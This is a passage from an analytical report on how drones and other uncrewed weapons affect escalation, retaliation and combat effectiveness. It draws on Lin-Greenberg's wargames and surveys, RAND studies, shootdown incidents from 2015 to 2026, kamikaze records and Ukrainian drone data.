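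Lin-Greenberg suggests that firing at a crewed aircraft shows a willingness to kill Americans, even if the pilot survives. That seems right, and it makes the restraint more dependable. If people reacted only to deaths, a rival that shot down a crewed aircraft would be treated as mildly as one that shot down a drone, as long as the pilot survived.

More than a third of the officers still wanted a show of force or an airstrike in response to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. One lieutenant colonel wrote that whether it had a crew "should be immaterial to the policy response".

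### Readiness to start an operation

The same officers were also asked whether they would launch an attack. Lin-Greenberg told them that a hostile state was developing chemical weapons and that the United States planned to destroy the factory. The mission had a moderate chance of success, and there was a 50% chance that the enemy would attack the force sent to carry it out. Only the type of force varied between groups. The mission would have been launched by 8% of officers told it would use special operations troops, 31% of those told it would use a crewed bomber, and 63% of those told it would use a remotely piloted aircraft. These percentages are rough because each group had only about 26 officers, but the difference between 2 of 25 officers for special operations troops and 17 of 27 for the remotely piloted aircraft is too large to attribute to chance.

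This is a clear case of moral hazard, because the factory, the enemy and the odds were the same each time. In the terms of the bridge example, only the potential losses to the officers' own side had changed, and that was enough for many officers to change their answer from no to yes.

Members of the public did not react this way at first. Among 303 people recruited online, 61% would have launched the mission with ground troops, 52% with a bomber and 57% with a drone, differences that were not statistically significant. Many seem to have thought that the chemical weapons had to be dealt with, whichever force was sent. Lin-Greenberg suspected that the question was also unrealistic, because ordinary citizens don't decide whether to launch raids. He therefore asked 1,609 people whether they approved of the government's plan, and varied the plan's chance of success.

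| Force | Approve when success is likely | Approve when success is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 53% | 16% |
| Crewed aircraft | 61% | 20% |
| Drones | 77% | 40% |

Replacing crewed aircraft with drones raised approval by 16 to 20 points. About a third of respondents who read about a drone mission likely to succeed gave the low risk to US forces as their reason, compared with 3% for crewed aircraft. Earlier surveys by Sarah Kreps, and by James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, also found Americans more willing to support drone operations.

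An absence of casualties raised support for force, but a better chance of success raised it by much more, between 37 and 41 points. More people approved of using ground troops who would probably succeed than drones that would probably fail. This supports an older argument by Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler that Americans' support for a war depends more on whether they expect to win than on casualties.

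Before the shootdown, the teams in the wargames had to plan a reconnaissance flight along Katunia's border. Six of the seven sent only a Predator, and the seventh sent a Predator and a crewed aircraft. This shows that planners prefer drones for a risky flight. Since every team had to send something, it does not show that drones cause flights that would otherwise never happen.

Players were less inclined to rely on drones for a show of force. In another scenario, set after a missile test, they could send a crewed B-2 bomber or an uncrewed equivalent. Lin-Greenberg told Military Times that some picked the crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game", and that many teams asked to send both. These choices suggest that military planners still accept the logic of Schelling's burning bridge.

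### Readiness to shoot

People are also more willing to shoot down drones than crewed aircraft. In another survey, Lin-Greenberg described an armed aircraft that was approaching a coalition base in the Middle East and ignoring radio calls. When the aircraft was a crewed Su-25 jet, 10% of the officers chose shooting it down as the highest appropriate response, compared with 51% when it was an Iranian-made Shahed 129 drone. Among the public, the figures were 9% and 36%.

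His wargame teams faced a similar intruder and responded similarly. The three teams facing a crewed jet wondered whether its pilot was lost, defecting or having radio trouble, and they planned to escort it away before taking stronger action. The four teams facing a drone were quicker to call the intrusion an attack and more willing to skip the intermediate steps, partly because, as a fighter pilot on one team pointed out, warning shots have little effect on an aircraft with no one aboard to see them.

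An expectation of restraint encouraged this. Several players and officers thought that shooting down a drone would not count as escalation because nobody would die. If both sides think this way, mild retaliation after each loss leads to more losses.

### More confrontations, milder ones

*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg 2025) combines the wargames and surveys with histories of American and Israeli drone operations. Besides better intelligence and milder retaliation, it offers a third reason why drones should keep crises small, which is that their attacks offend the target's honour less. It also gives more weight to moral hazard than Lin-Greenberg's early articles did. A report on one of his talks, also titled *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi 2026), lists both an "escalation control effect" and a "moral hazard effect". Lin-Greenberg describes the combination as "more but milder conflicts",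 as quoted in the Center for International Policy's *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*.

Whether drones lead to more war or less depends on how many more confrontations they cause and how much less likely each one is to escalate. Suppose there are ten confrontations a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 10% chance of growing into a serious crisis, which makes one serious crisis a year on average. If drones cut that chance to 4%, 20 confrontations a year would lead to an average of 0.8 serious crises, and 30 would lead to 1.2. The experiments record what people say they would do in one imaginary incident. They don't measure how often such incidents would occur or how many would end in war.

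The officers' survey answers show that using drones can make retaliation rarer after each loss but more common overall. On 1,000 occasions when a government might send a crewed bomber, it would go ahead 31% of the time, the other side would shoot down 10% of the aircraft, and the government would answer 57% of those losses with an airstrike. That comes to about 18 airstrikes. With drones, the government would go ahead 63% of the time, lose 51% of the aircraft and answer 21% of the losses with an airstrike, for a total of about 68. If the other side were no more likely to shoot down drones than crewed aircraft, the drone total would fall to about 14. These percentages come from three different scenarios and only from Americans, so the totals are not predictions.

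The restraint experiments compare a drone flight with a crewed flight on the same mission, which is fair if the drone replaces a crewed aircraft. But if the government would otherwise have sent nobody, even a mild incident is one that would not have happened without the drone. The officers' answers about the chemical weapons factory suggest that the government would otherwise have sent nobody on roughly half of the drone missions.

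PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, published a critical note on the book with a related complaint, that Lin-Greenberg's evidence covers single incidents but his policy advice reads as though drones reshape whole conflicts. The note also cites his admission that drones shrink the range of settlements both rivals could accept, which Fearon's model predicts when a side loses less by fighting.

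Lin-Greenberg is more careful than his book's promotional summary, and the evidence supports little beyond what he claims. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he writes in the book that the remote revolution "does not suggest that drones prevent war", and that the trends he found are a matter of probability. The promotional summary describes his findings as conclusive proof that drones are far less destabilising than people commonly argue.

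### RAND's wargame with autonomous systems

The aircraft in Lin-Greenberg's experiments all had remote pilots or crews on board. In 2020 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues on machines that act for themselves. Wong's team ran a wargame with artificial intelligence and autonomous systems, in which players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces.

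The players signaled resolve and commitment by switching systems to different levels of autonomy, much as a government might put its forces on alert. But the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. A drone team's plan to fly a show of force instead of bombing a missile site works only if someone on the other side notices the difference.

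The results on deterrence were mixed. Crewed systems might deter better than uncrewed ones, as Schelling would have expected. But replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker security commitment, so an ally would not necessarily feel abandoned if American drones replaced American troops.

Wong and colleagues call their work exploratory. A game like this can show that machine speed could plausibly lead to unwanted escalation, but not how likely that is. It also leaves the effect of self-preservation unclear, because a fast machine could escalate by accident whether or not it protected itself. To separate the effects of speed and self-preservation, a game would need to give some teams fast systems that withdraw when threatened and other teams equally fast systems that do not.

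Another RAND study from the same year, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), put remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles into a tabletop game. It examined how well they performed in fights between small ground units, so it is more relevant to tactics than to whether a crisis spreads.

### How far the results carry

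Lin-Greenberg's players were Americans planning for American commanders. He told Military Times in 2019 that he had not run the study with foreign officers. A retired Chinese officer of about one-star rank had talked to him about crewed aircraft and drones much as an American would, which is encouraging but is only one conversation. The players also weren't elected politicians, who may care more about public anger, and they all knew that no war would follow. That could have made them bolder than in a real crisis, although it is hard to see why it would affect only the teams whose scenario included a dead crew.

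Restraint may also depend on the aircraft being expendable. One player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", and another said that an extremely sensitive aircraft might justify sending special forces or bombing the wreckage. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a review of naval operations by an American research organisation, concludes that the pressure to retaliate is lower when there are no casualties, but that valuable technology may still call for action to recover or destroy it. The survey partly addresses this concern, because most officers held back even over a Global Hawk, which costs much more than a Predator. It doesn't show whether they would do the same if their force were running out of aircraft.

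Every experiment also stopped after a single loss. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that repeated attacks could bring stronger responses, especially from a country with a small fleet. The team that threatened armed retaliation for the next shootdown might well have ordered strikes if the game had gone on to a second round. A government that had not retaliated for five losses could surprise a rival by retaliating after the next one, because the rival had come to believe it could safely shoot at the government's drones.

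The largest gap in the evidence concerns weapons that choose their own targets. In the shootdown experiments, the lost drone was an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft with a remote pilot. The restraint that followed should carry over to an autonomous aircraft shot down in the same circumstances. But an autonomous weapon may also start a confrontation by firing when no person meant it to. If it kills people, their government has no obvious reason to respond with more restraint just because the weapon had no crew.

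No experiment described here let the weapon decide to fire and then asked the side it attacked how they would respond. The side that owned the weapon could call the attack a malfunction, and the other side might accept this and hold back. The intruder games give some reason to doubt that, because players looked hard for an innocent explanation when the aircraft had a pilot but were more inclined to assume that somebody had sent a drone to attack them.

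## Real incidents in which uncrewed aircraft were shot down or struck

Governments that lose a drone to another state's forces have usually responded without force, much as the players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames did. In at least one clear exception, the United States bombed Iranian military sites in May 2026 after Iran shot down an uncrewed MQ-1. Ten days later, it struck similar kinds of targets after losing a crewed helicopter.

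### Turkey's two shootdowns in 2015

On 16 October 2015 Turkey shot down a small drone that had crossed its border. Lin-Greenberg identifies it as Russian and reports that Moscow publicly ignored the loss and took no visible action. On 24 November Turkish F-16s shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber near the Syrian border. According to Casagrande's *Russian Airstrikes in Syria* (2015), Syrian rebels killed one of its pilots, and Russia lost a marine and a helicopter in the rescue mission. This time Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. According to a Seton Hall University report, Russia also imposed sanctions, ended visa-free travel and moved long-range S-400 air defence missiles to a base 30 miles from the Turkish border. It did not attack Turkey itself, a NATO member.

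The World, an American public radio programme, calls the two incidents "a grim A-B test". Turkey's policy was the same in both. After Syria shot down a Turkish warplane in 2012, Turkey announced that it would react strongly to any violation of its borders. Crisis Group quotes the Turkish prime minister promising in October 2015 to respond "even if it's a bird flying over the border". Turkey had also shot down a crewed Syrian helicopter and two Syrian jets in 2013 and 2014. The two incidents therefore don't show whether attackers prefer targets with nobody aboard, because Turkey was shooting at both kinds.

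The October incident is also a weak test of how a drone's owner reacts. RUSI's *Of Falcons and Fencers*, an analysis by a British defence institute, described the drone as "of unknown nationality" and its Russian origin as only suspected. Russia could leave a small drone unclaimed far more easily than a bomber with a dead pilot. Its silence in October might have come from the lack of a crew, the low price or the chance to deny that the drone was Russian, and comparing the two incidents can't show which of these mattered.

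### The Global Hawk and the cancelled strike

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk drone that cost about $130 million. The United States prepared to bomb three sites in response. President Trump wrote the next day that he had stopped the attack ten minutes before it was due, after a general told him it would kill 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. American officials told reporters that the military had carried out a cyberattack on Iranian systems instead.

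Trump also said, in remarks that Lin-Greenberg quotes, "We had nobody in the drone", and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The person who makes such a decision rarely names the factor that researchers want to study. The World goes further and concludes that the lack of a crew kept the shootdown from starting a wider war.

That may be right, but the planners knew from the start that nobody had been aboard, and the strike still came within ten minutes of happening. By Trump's account, he called it off after comparing the loss of an empty aircraft with the deaths of 150 Iranians. He might well have approved a strike on an unoccupied radar station.

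A senior commander in Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that a crewed American patrol aircraft with about 35 people aboard had been flying near the drone, and that Iran had chosen not to shoot at it. The claim made Iran look good, so it deserves some suspicion. If it is true, it gives some direct evidence of how the attacker chose between a crewed and an uncrewed target at the same time and place, which is closer to an experiment than almost anything else in the record.

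### The collision over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of a US Air Force drone in international airspace over the Black Sea, then struck it, and the drone was lost. The United States protested, published the drone's video of the encounter and kept flying in the region, but did not use force.

A collision in 2001 shows how the presence of a crew can make an incident harder to resolve. A Chinese fighter hit an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese airfield. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days while the two governments argued over the wording of an apology. Over the Black Sea there was no crew to detain, and the Russian pilot flew home. The calm afterwards depended partly on his survival, because Moscow might have blamed the drone if he had died.

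### A drone and a helicopter in 2026

The best comparison so far between shooting down a drone and shooting down a crewed aircraft comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire took effect in April, but both sides kept breaking it. Within ten days that spring, Iran shot down an American drone and, by the American account, a crewed helicopter. Both aircraft were American and were over the same stretch of water. The helicopter's crew survived, so deaths do not complicate the comparison as they did in 2015.

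US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, described its response to the first loss in *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026). It gave its account of the second in *U.S. Completes Strikes in Response to Iran’s Attack on Apache* (2026).

| | MQ-1 drone, 30–31 May | Apache helicopter, 9 June |
|---|---|---|
| People aboard | None | Two, both rescued |
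| American targets | Air defences, radar and drone control sites, two one-way attack drones | Air defences, drone control stations, radar sites |
| CENTCOM's description | "Measured and deliberate" | "A proportional response" |

The lists of targets for the responses to the Apache and drone incidents barely differ, although Lin-Greenberg's survey suggests that the response to the Apache would be noticeably harsher, because respondents reacted more strongly to a rescued pilot than to a lost drone. Trump seemed ambivalent about the helicopter. He said the incident was not "a big deal" and stressed that "the pilot is fine" (Stewart, Gebeily and Ramadan, 2026, *US launches new strikes on Iran after helicopter downed*), but he also announced that the United States "must, of necessity, respond" (Michigan Public, 2026, *U.S. and Iran exchange strikes after Apache helicopter is downed*).

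The exchange that followed the Apache incident was larger. Iran launched attacks in Bahrain and Kuwait and said it had also targeted an air base in Jordan that hosted American forces. On 10 June the United States struck again, targeting surveillance, communications and air defence sites "across Iran", according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Complete Latest Strikes in Iran* (2026). The Apache's crew had been safe for hours before the first American bomb fell, which makes it hard to attribute the larger exchange to them.

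The May strikes may also have had less to do with the drone's loss than the table suggests. CENTCOM listed the loss among several "aggressive Iranian actions" and said that the two attack drones it destroyed had threatened ships. On 5 June, between the two incidents, American forces bombed radar sites at Goruk and on Qeshm Island, which they had also hit in May. CENTCOM said this was because Iran had launched drones towards the Strait of Hormuz, and did not mention a lost American aircraft. The United States evidently had several reasons to bomb these sites, and might have done so in May even if the MQ-1 had not been lost.

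CENTCOM said the drone had been over international waters, while Iran's Revolutionary Guards said it had entered Iranian airspace, according to the Free Press Journal's *US CENTCOM Conducts Self-Defence Strikes On Iranian Drone & Radar Sites*.

Despite these doubts, the May strikes rule out the strongest version of the restraint argument, that states will not use force over a machine. They also suggest why Trump cancelled a strike over a far more expensive drone in 2019. The United States and Iran were at peace then, and bombing Iran would have been a major escalation. By May 2026 they had been at war for three months, the ceasefire was fragile, and one more raid on a radar site changed little.

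The Apache incident is evidence of how a government reacts when an uncrewed weapon hits its people and nobody admits ordering the attack. CENTCOM at first gave no cause for the crash, but an American official told Stewart and colleagues that an Iranian one-way attack drone had brought the helicopter down. Iranian state media cited a military source who denied any offensive air operations in the strait during the previous 24 hours. Iran's foreign minister did not address the incident directly, but warned that foreign forces in the region risked accidents and crossfire. Washington began its strikes the same day, though it could have accepted the hint of an accident. This is only one case, during a war, but it gives some reason to doubt that calling an attack a malfunction would do much to calm the side whose people were hit.

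### Losses in wars already under way

Most of the drones the United States has lost to enemy fire went down in conflicts where American forces were already bombing the other side. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in operations against Iran by early October. Of these, 49 were uncrewed: 45 Reapers, three MQ-1s and the Triton that crashed in April.

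*Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (ABC News, 2026) cites an official who said Iran had shot down about 30 Reapers by 8 July. At $16 million each, they cost about $480 million, nearly as much as four Global Hawks. Iran claimed to have shot down another on 7 July, during American strikes. The United States struck again the next day, citing Iranian aggression against commercial ships, according to CENTCOM, and it kept sending Reapers. In May, the Air Force's top officer had told Congress that the Reaper was a "most valuable player" in the war and that no other aircraft came close to its number of strikes.

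The United States has also lost MQ-9 Reaper drones over Yemen. Gambrell (2024), in *Another MQ-9 Reaper drone goes down in Yemen*, reported what may have been the third such loss in a single month. During a US bombing campaign against them in the spring of 2025, the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, shot down seven Reapers in under six weeks.

When a government already plans to keep bombing its enemy, outsiders can't tell whether the next raid is retaliation for a lost drone. These losses therefore can't all be counted as cases of restraint, and they can't show that losing a drone provokes fewer strikes than losing a crewed aircraft.

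A downed crew can widen a fight before anyone decides to retaliate, an effect the surveys missed. In April Iranian fire brought down an F-15E over Iran, and American forces went in to find its two airmen. They recovered the pilot quickly and the weapons officer two days later. During the rescue, they deliberately destroyed two of their own MC-130J transports, a rescue helicopter was damaged, and an A-10 supporting the operation took enemy fire and crashed after its pilot ejected over Kuwait. The Congressional Research Service also lists four light attack helicopters that American forces destroyed during rescue operations. Russia had also lost a marine and a helicopter in the search after the Su-24 was shot down. Two of the wargame teams that lost a crew likewise planned to send troops across the border for the remains.

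A downed drone's wreckage may contain secrets worth recovering, but a force can bomb the wreckage or leave it behind. Uncrewed aircraft offer this benefit whether or not their loss makes anyone angry.

### Intruders over NATO territory and drones taken at sea

On the night of 9 September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot several of them down. Russia did not retaliate. On 19 September three crewed Russian MiG-31s flew through Estonian airspace for about 12 minutes, and NATO jets intercepted them without firing. Poland and Estonia both asked for formal consultations with their NATO allies.

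This looks much like the survey results, in which respondents were much more willing to fire at a drone than at a crewed jet. The comparison is rough because the drones had crossed into Poland during a large attack on Ukraine and could have carried explosives, while the jets stayed over the sea. Between the two incidents, a Russian drone spent most of an hour over Romania. Romanian pilots did not shoot it down because of the danger to people below, whom a falling drone could kill.

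At sea, an opponent can pick a drone up. In December 2016 Chinese sailors took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea while the US Navy ship that had launched it was nearby, and China returned it five days later. In the summer of 2022 Iranian ships twice seized small American sailing drones and gave them up after US warships intervened. None of these seizures led to shooting. An uncrewed vessel has no one aboard to resist boarding, and taking it creates no prisoners. But having a crew doesn't always prevent seizure. In January 2016 Iran captured two US Navy boats with ten sailors aboard and released them the next day.

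### Milder reactions and more attacks

The surveys suggested that mild reactions to lost drones can invite more attacks on them. The incidents offer some support for this, because they suggest that both attackers and owners care whether somebody is aboard. Iran claimed to have spared the crewed patrol aircraft in 2019, and NATO treated drones and jets differently. Owners reacted mildly to the loss of the Global Hawk and to the Black Sea collision.

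The number of drones shot down is much poorer evidence of whether attackers prefer to target them, because governments choose where to send them. If Iran fired at every American aircraft within range, regardless of whether it had a crew, and nine in ten were drones, then drones would make up nine-tenths of its kills, assuming all the aircraft were equally easy to hit. The Reaper was also easier to hit than a fighter because, according to ABC News, it was designed to operate where the United States controlled the air. To find out whether attackers prefer drones, researchers would need to know how many aircraft of each kind came within range and survived, and militaries seldom publish those numbers.

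A commander who sends a drone because its loss would be tolerable has more or less decided in advance not to react strongly if it is lost. Mild reactions to lost drones may therefore partly reflect the missions drones are sent on.

Secrecy also distorts the record. Lin-Greenberg points out that a government can more easily disavow or hide the loss of a drone, because the enemy has no captive or body to display. Officials who were not authorised to speak publicly disclosed that Iran had shot down at least two more MQ-1s in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Iran downed at least 2 unmanned American aircraft in recent days*. Governments presumably find it easiest to hide the losses they don't intend to avenge. If so, public lists of incidents make states look more willing to retaliate for lost drones than they are. Secret retaliation has the opposite effect. The 2019 cyberattack, for example,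 would have gone uncounted if officials had kept quiet about it.

An aircraft's price explains less than one might expect about whether an attack on it leads to an airstrike. If price were decisive, the attack on the $130 million Global Hawk would have led to one, and the attack on the much cheaper MQ-1 would not have.

### Rules written for crews

A Russian pilot could treat an American drone so roughly over the Black Sea partly because the relevant agreement did not protect it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in 1972, after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It requires commanders to approach each other with caution and bans simulated attacks, but its definition of aircraft covers only "manned" military craft. *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), a proposal published by War on the Rocks and the Center for a New American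 Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the fighter's actions would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

The proposal is mainly about the United States and China, whose forces meet often in the western Pacific. It recommends that they amend their existing agreements to cover uncrewed systems, and that countries update the wider rules for ships and aircraft. It also suggests:

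- standard signals and communications for uncrewed craft
- a way to show that an operator has lost control of one
- zones that armed uncrewed systems would stay out of
- a promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed systems

If China would not agree, the United States and its allies could adopt some of these measures alone.

Extending the old rules to drones seems the easiest step, since pilots already know them and the other side can see a violation. However, two pilots who fly too close may both die, which gives each a reason to obey the rules even when nobody is watching. That reason may not apply to a drone's software, so the agreement would have to bind the people who set its limits. Protecting drones also creates a moral hazard, because if opponents had to treat a cheap drone as carefully as a crewed aircraft, its owner could send many more of them close to a rival's coast.

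A signal for lost control addresses a danger that the old agreement never had to consider, because a crewed aircraft almost always has somebody aboard who can explain what it is doing. But a government could switch the signal on before a deliberate attack and call the result an accident. A rival would probably trust the signal only after seeing it used honestly in several harmless incidents.

War on the Rocks concedes, based on scenario exercises, that such measures may not hold in a full crisis. It adds that uncrewed systems could also help keep a crisis stable. The rules would therefore be most useful in ordinary peacetime encounters like the one over the Black Sea. They would have helped much less in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, where the two sides were already exchanging fire and Washington was unwilling to accept that a drone had hit its helicopter by mistake.

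## Combat records of pilots and machines not expected to return

A small attack drone in Ukraine has no crew, can't return and costs a few hundred dollars, so its record can't show which of these makes it effective. Other weapons share only some of these traits. Japan's suicide pilots of 1944 and 1945 gave up the return flight but flew ordinary crewed warplanes. Ukraine's night bombers are cheap and have no crew, but their operators want them back. Together, the records suggest that giving up survival helps mainly when the attacker was unlikely to survive anyway.

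### Japan's suicide pilots

By mid-1944 a Japanese pilot who attacked an American fleet had little chance of getting home. On 19 June, in the Battle of the Philippine Sea, Japan lost 243 aircraft in 373 sorties, according to the Center for Naval Analyses' 1970 study *Defense Against Kamikaze Attacks in World War II*. That October Vice Admiral Takijiro Ohnishi formed units in the Philippines whose pilots would crash bomb-carrying fighters into ships. On 25 October one of these pilots sank the escort carrier St. Lo with a single hit.

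The US Navy's *Anti-Suicide Action Summary* (1945) compared suicide planes with all other Japanese planes that came within range of ships' guns between October 1944 and April 1945.

| | Suicide planes | Other planes |
|---|---|---|
| Came within gun range | 784 | 2,152 |
| Hits on ships | 216 | 58 |
| Hits per plane | 28% | 2.7% |
| Planes lost to gunfire or in crashes | 784 | 356 |
| Planes lost per hit | 3.6 | 6.1 |

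Japan's suicide planes hit ships ten times as often as its other planes did. Japan also lost fewer planes per hit in suicide attacks, even though it lost every suicide plane and only about a sixth of the others.

Much of the protection that anti-aircraft guns gave ships had come from frightening pilots. About four-fifths of the planes not making suicide attacks neither hit a ship nor were shot down by the guns, and some of their pilots had presumably turned away or dropped their bombs too early. Fleet headquarters wrote in April 1945 that this psychological effect was "inoperative against the suicide plane" (Naval History and Heritage Command, *The Most Difficult Antiaircraft Problem Yet Faced By the Fleet*). Gunners facing suicide planes had to stop the attack itself, like the defenders of the bridge in the earlier example.

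The table doesn't include the further attacks a plane could make if it got home. An ordinary plane facing only the ships' guns had about a 17% chance of loss per attack, so it would average six attacks and 0.16 hits in total before it was lost. A suicide plane averaged 0.28 hits in its only attack, or 1.7 times as many. But American fighters also destroyed planes on the way in, about half of them at Okinawa by the Center for Naval Analyses' estimate. With that risk added, an ordinary plane would average only 1.7 attacks and 0.023 hits in total, while a suicide plane would average 0.14 hits, six times as many. The worse a pilot's chances of getting home, the less Japan gave up by not planning for his return. A Japanese general who had supervised the design of a suicide bomb told American interrogators after the war that, against overwhelming enemy strength, it was "scientifically more efficient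 to adopt kamikaze tactics".

### Doubts about the tenfold advantage

The "other planes" included scouts and planes sent to harass, which may never have tried to hit anything. If half of the other planes were not attacking, the hit rate for the rest was 5.4%, and the suicide pilots' advantage shrinks to about five times. The advantage would disappear only if nine in ten of the other planes were scouts or harassers, which is hard to believe. The Navy's analysts also had to guess what many pilots who were shot down early had intended, and they divided these planes between the two groups in proportion to the known cases.

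Counts of the ordinary attackers' hits differ too. For October to January, the US Navy gives 41 hits by 1,240 planes, or 3.3%. For the Philippines campaign, which covers nearly the same period, the Naval History and Heritage Command gives 23 hits by 1,092 planes, or 2.1% (it prints 1.3%, apparently by mistake). Both put the suicide planes' hit rate at about 32%, roughly 10 to 15 times that of the ordinary attackers in that campaign.

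Counting from take-off gives lower rates. The Center for Naval Analyses estimates that 27% of suicide sorties in the Philippines and 15% at Okinawa hit or damaged a ship. It also cites a wartime finding that suicide attacks were 7 to 10 times as effective per sortie as conventional ones. The number of pilots who came back is uncertain. Two Japanese accounts of the Philippines campaign each cover between 420 and 450 suicide sorties, but one lists 43 returns and the other 179.

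The largest doubt about the comparison is that some of the tenfold advantage came from better guidance. A pilot who meant to crash could steer until impact, while a bomb of that era fell unguided once released. A modern missile provides that guidance to a pilot who wants to live. The plane also added its own weight and fuel to the bomb. A suicide hit put a larger American carrier out of operation for 4.3 weeks on average, compared with 0.7 weeks for a bomb hit.

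Japan's suicide pilots also became less skilled. The first attackers came from one of its better squadrons, but commanders soon kept trained pilots for escort flights and sent novices with 30 to 50 hours of flying on the suicide attacks. The hit rate fell between the two campaigns, although worse aircraft and better American defences also contributed. Japan lost both campaigns even though suicide planes, in only 10 of the Pacific war's 44 months, accounted for 48% of all the US warships damaged in the war.

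### Attack drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's standard small attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies by hand while watching its camera feed through goggles. *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine’s Drone War* (Peterson, 2026) gives the country's projected capacity for 2026 as 7 million drones of all kinds, up from about 5,000 in 2022. Ukrainian drones hit more than 800,000 targets between the start of January and 22 June 2026, or about 4,600 a day, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони від початку року уразили 800 тисяч ворожих цілей* (2026). If roughly half of all sorties hit something, Ukraine was flying around 9,000 sorties a day.

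The best-documented hit rate comes from Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who volunteered in a Ukrainian drone team and published his records in 2025. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Beyond the Gauntlet* summarises his records, in which the warhead went off on target in 43% of sorties, or in 20% to 30% of missions if those cancelled before launch count as failures. Enemy jamming defeated 31% of sorties. Peterson reports a Ukrainian operator's data from one sector in February 2026, where FPV units hit with 50% to 60% of their drones and artillery units hit with 0.5% to 1.5% of their shells.

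At $300 to $500 a drone, Jajcay's hit rate implies a cost of about $700 to $1,200 per hit. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, put the average cost at about $918 per Russian soldier eliminated over the previous year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *"Мадяр" назвав вартість ліквідації одного окупанта для України* (2026). The two figures are consistent, though neither probably includes the pilots' pay and training.

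The share of casualties that drones cause is much harder to establish. Ukraine's military command claimed 35,351 Russian casualties in March 2026 and attributed 96% of them to drones. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives a matching defence ministry count of 33,989 drone casualties for that month. The same count was 27,829 for the first 25 days of October, or about 1,100 a day. But UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* (2026) reports a General Staff total nearly twice as large as March's. If October's daily rate continued through November, drones would account for about half of that total.

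Drones may have hit more people in November than in October. The Unmanned Systems Forces, only one of the organisations that fly them, counted 20,002 soldiers struck in November, up 19% from October, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). If hits by all drone units rose by as much, drones' share would be nearly 60%, still far below 96%. The gap probably arises because the totals were compiled using different methods. Because drones film their hits and artillery shells don't, a total that relied on video would leave out many of the people hit by artillery. The Kyiv Independent puts small drones' share of all battlefield casualties at around 80%, which seems a more reasonable working figure than 96%, although every number here comes from Ukrainian officials or media.

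Being willing to lose a drone doesn't help when its pilot can't see. *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the drone forces' daily count fell from 688 to 437 on 13 November, when Russian troops attacked under fog.

### Price and reuse

Armies can lose thousands of drones a day only because the drones are cheap. The American Switchblade-300, like an FPV drone, has no crew and destroys itself on its target, but Inside Unmanned Systems puts its cost at more than 100 times that of a typical $500 FPV drone. Even if every Switchblade hit its target, each hit would cost over $50,000, more than forty times what Jajcay's team spent per hit.

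Ukraine's Vampire, a six-rotor bomber drone that flies mostly at night, shows how returning from missions can lower the cost of each attack. It cost roughly $8,500 in 2025 and reportedly averages 69 sorties before it is lost, or about $123 in airframe costs per sortie. It may drop three or four munitions each time. A one-way FPV drone costs $300 to $500 and delivers one munition. Some analysts think heavy bomber drones cause as many casualties as FPV drones.

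The Vampire is cheaper per sortie than a disposable $500 drone if it survives more than 17 sorties on average, which requires a loss rate below about 6% per sortie. Its reported average implies a loss rate of about 1.4%, so Ukraine's night bombers are still well below the threshold. Japan's ordinary attackers were far above any such threshold in 1944.

The United States used LUCAS, a cheap long-range one-way drone modelled on Iran's Shahed-136, against Iran when the war began on 28 February 2026. Each LUCAS costs about $35,000, so a $16 million Reaper costs as much as about 450 of them. If half of a group of LUCAS drones got through, each hit would cost $70,000 in airframes; if only a tenth did, it would cost $350,000. In the same war, American commanders also flew Reapers and Tritons that they very much wanted back, so the military valued the survival of its various uncrewed aircraft quite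 differently.

| Weapon | Crew aboard | User wants it back | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese suicide plane | Yes | No | That of an ordinary warplane, at first |
| FPV drone | No | No | $300–500 |
| LUCAS | No | No | About $35,000 |
| Switchblade-300 | No | No | Over $50,000 |
| Vampire | No | Yes | About $8,500 |
| MQ-9 Reaper | No | Yes | About $16 million |

### Saturation and decoys

Saturation means sending more attackers than the defence can deal with at once. Suppose a ship has time to fire at ten planes and stops nine of them. If ten attack, one gets through. If thirty attack, 21 get through, because the gunners never fire at 20 of them. For one-way weapons, the number used per arrival drops from 10 to about 1.4. A commander who can accept losing thirty aircraft in an afternoon can therefore use saturation when a more careful one can't.

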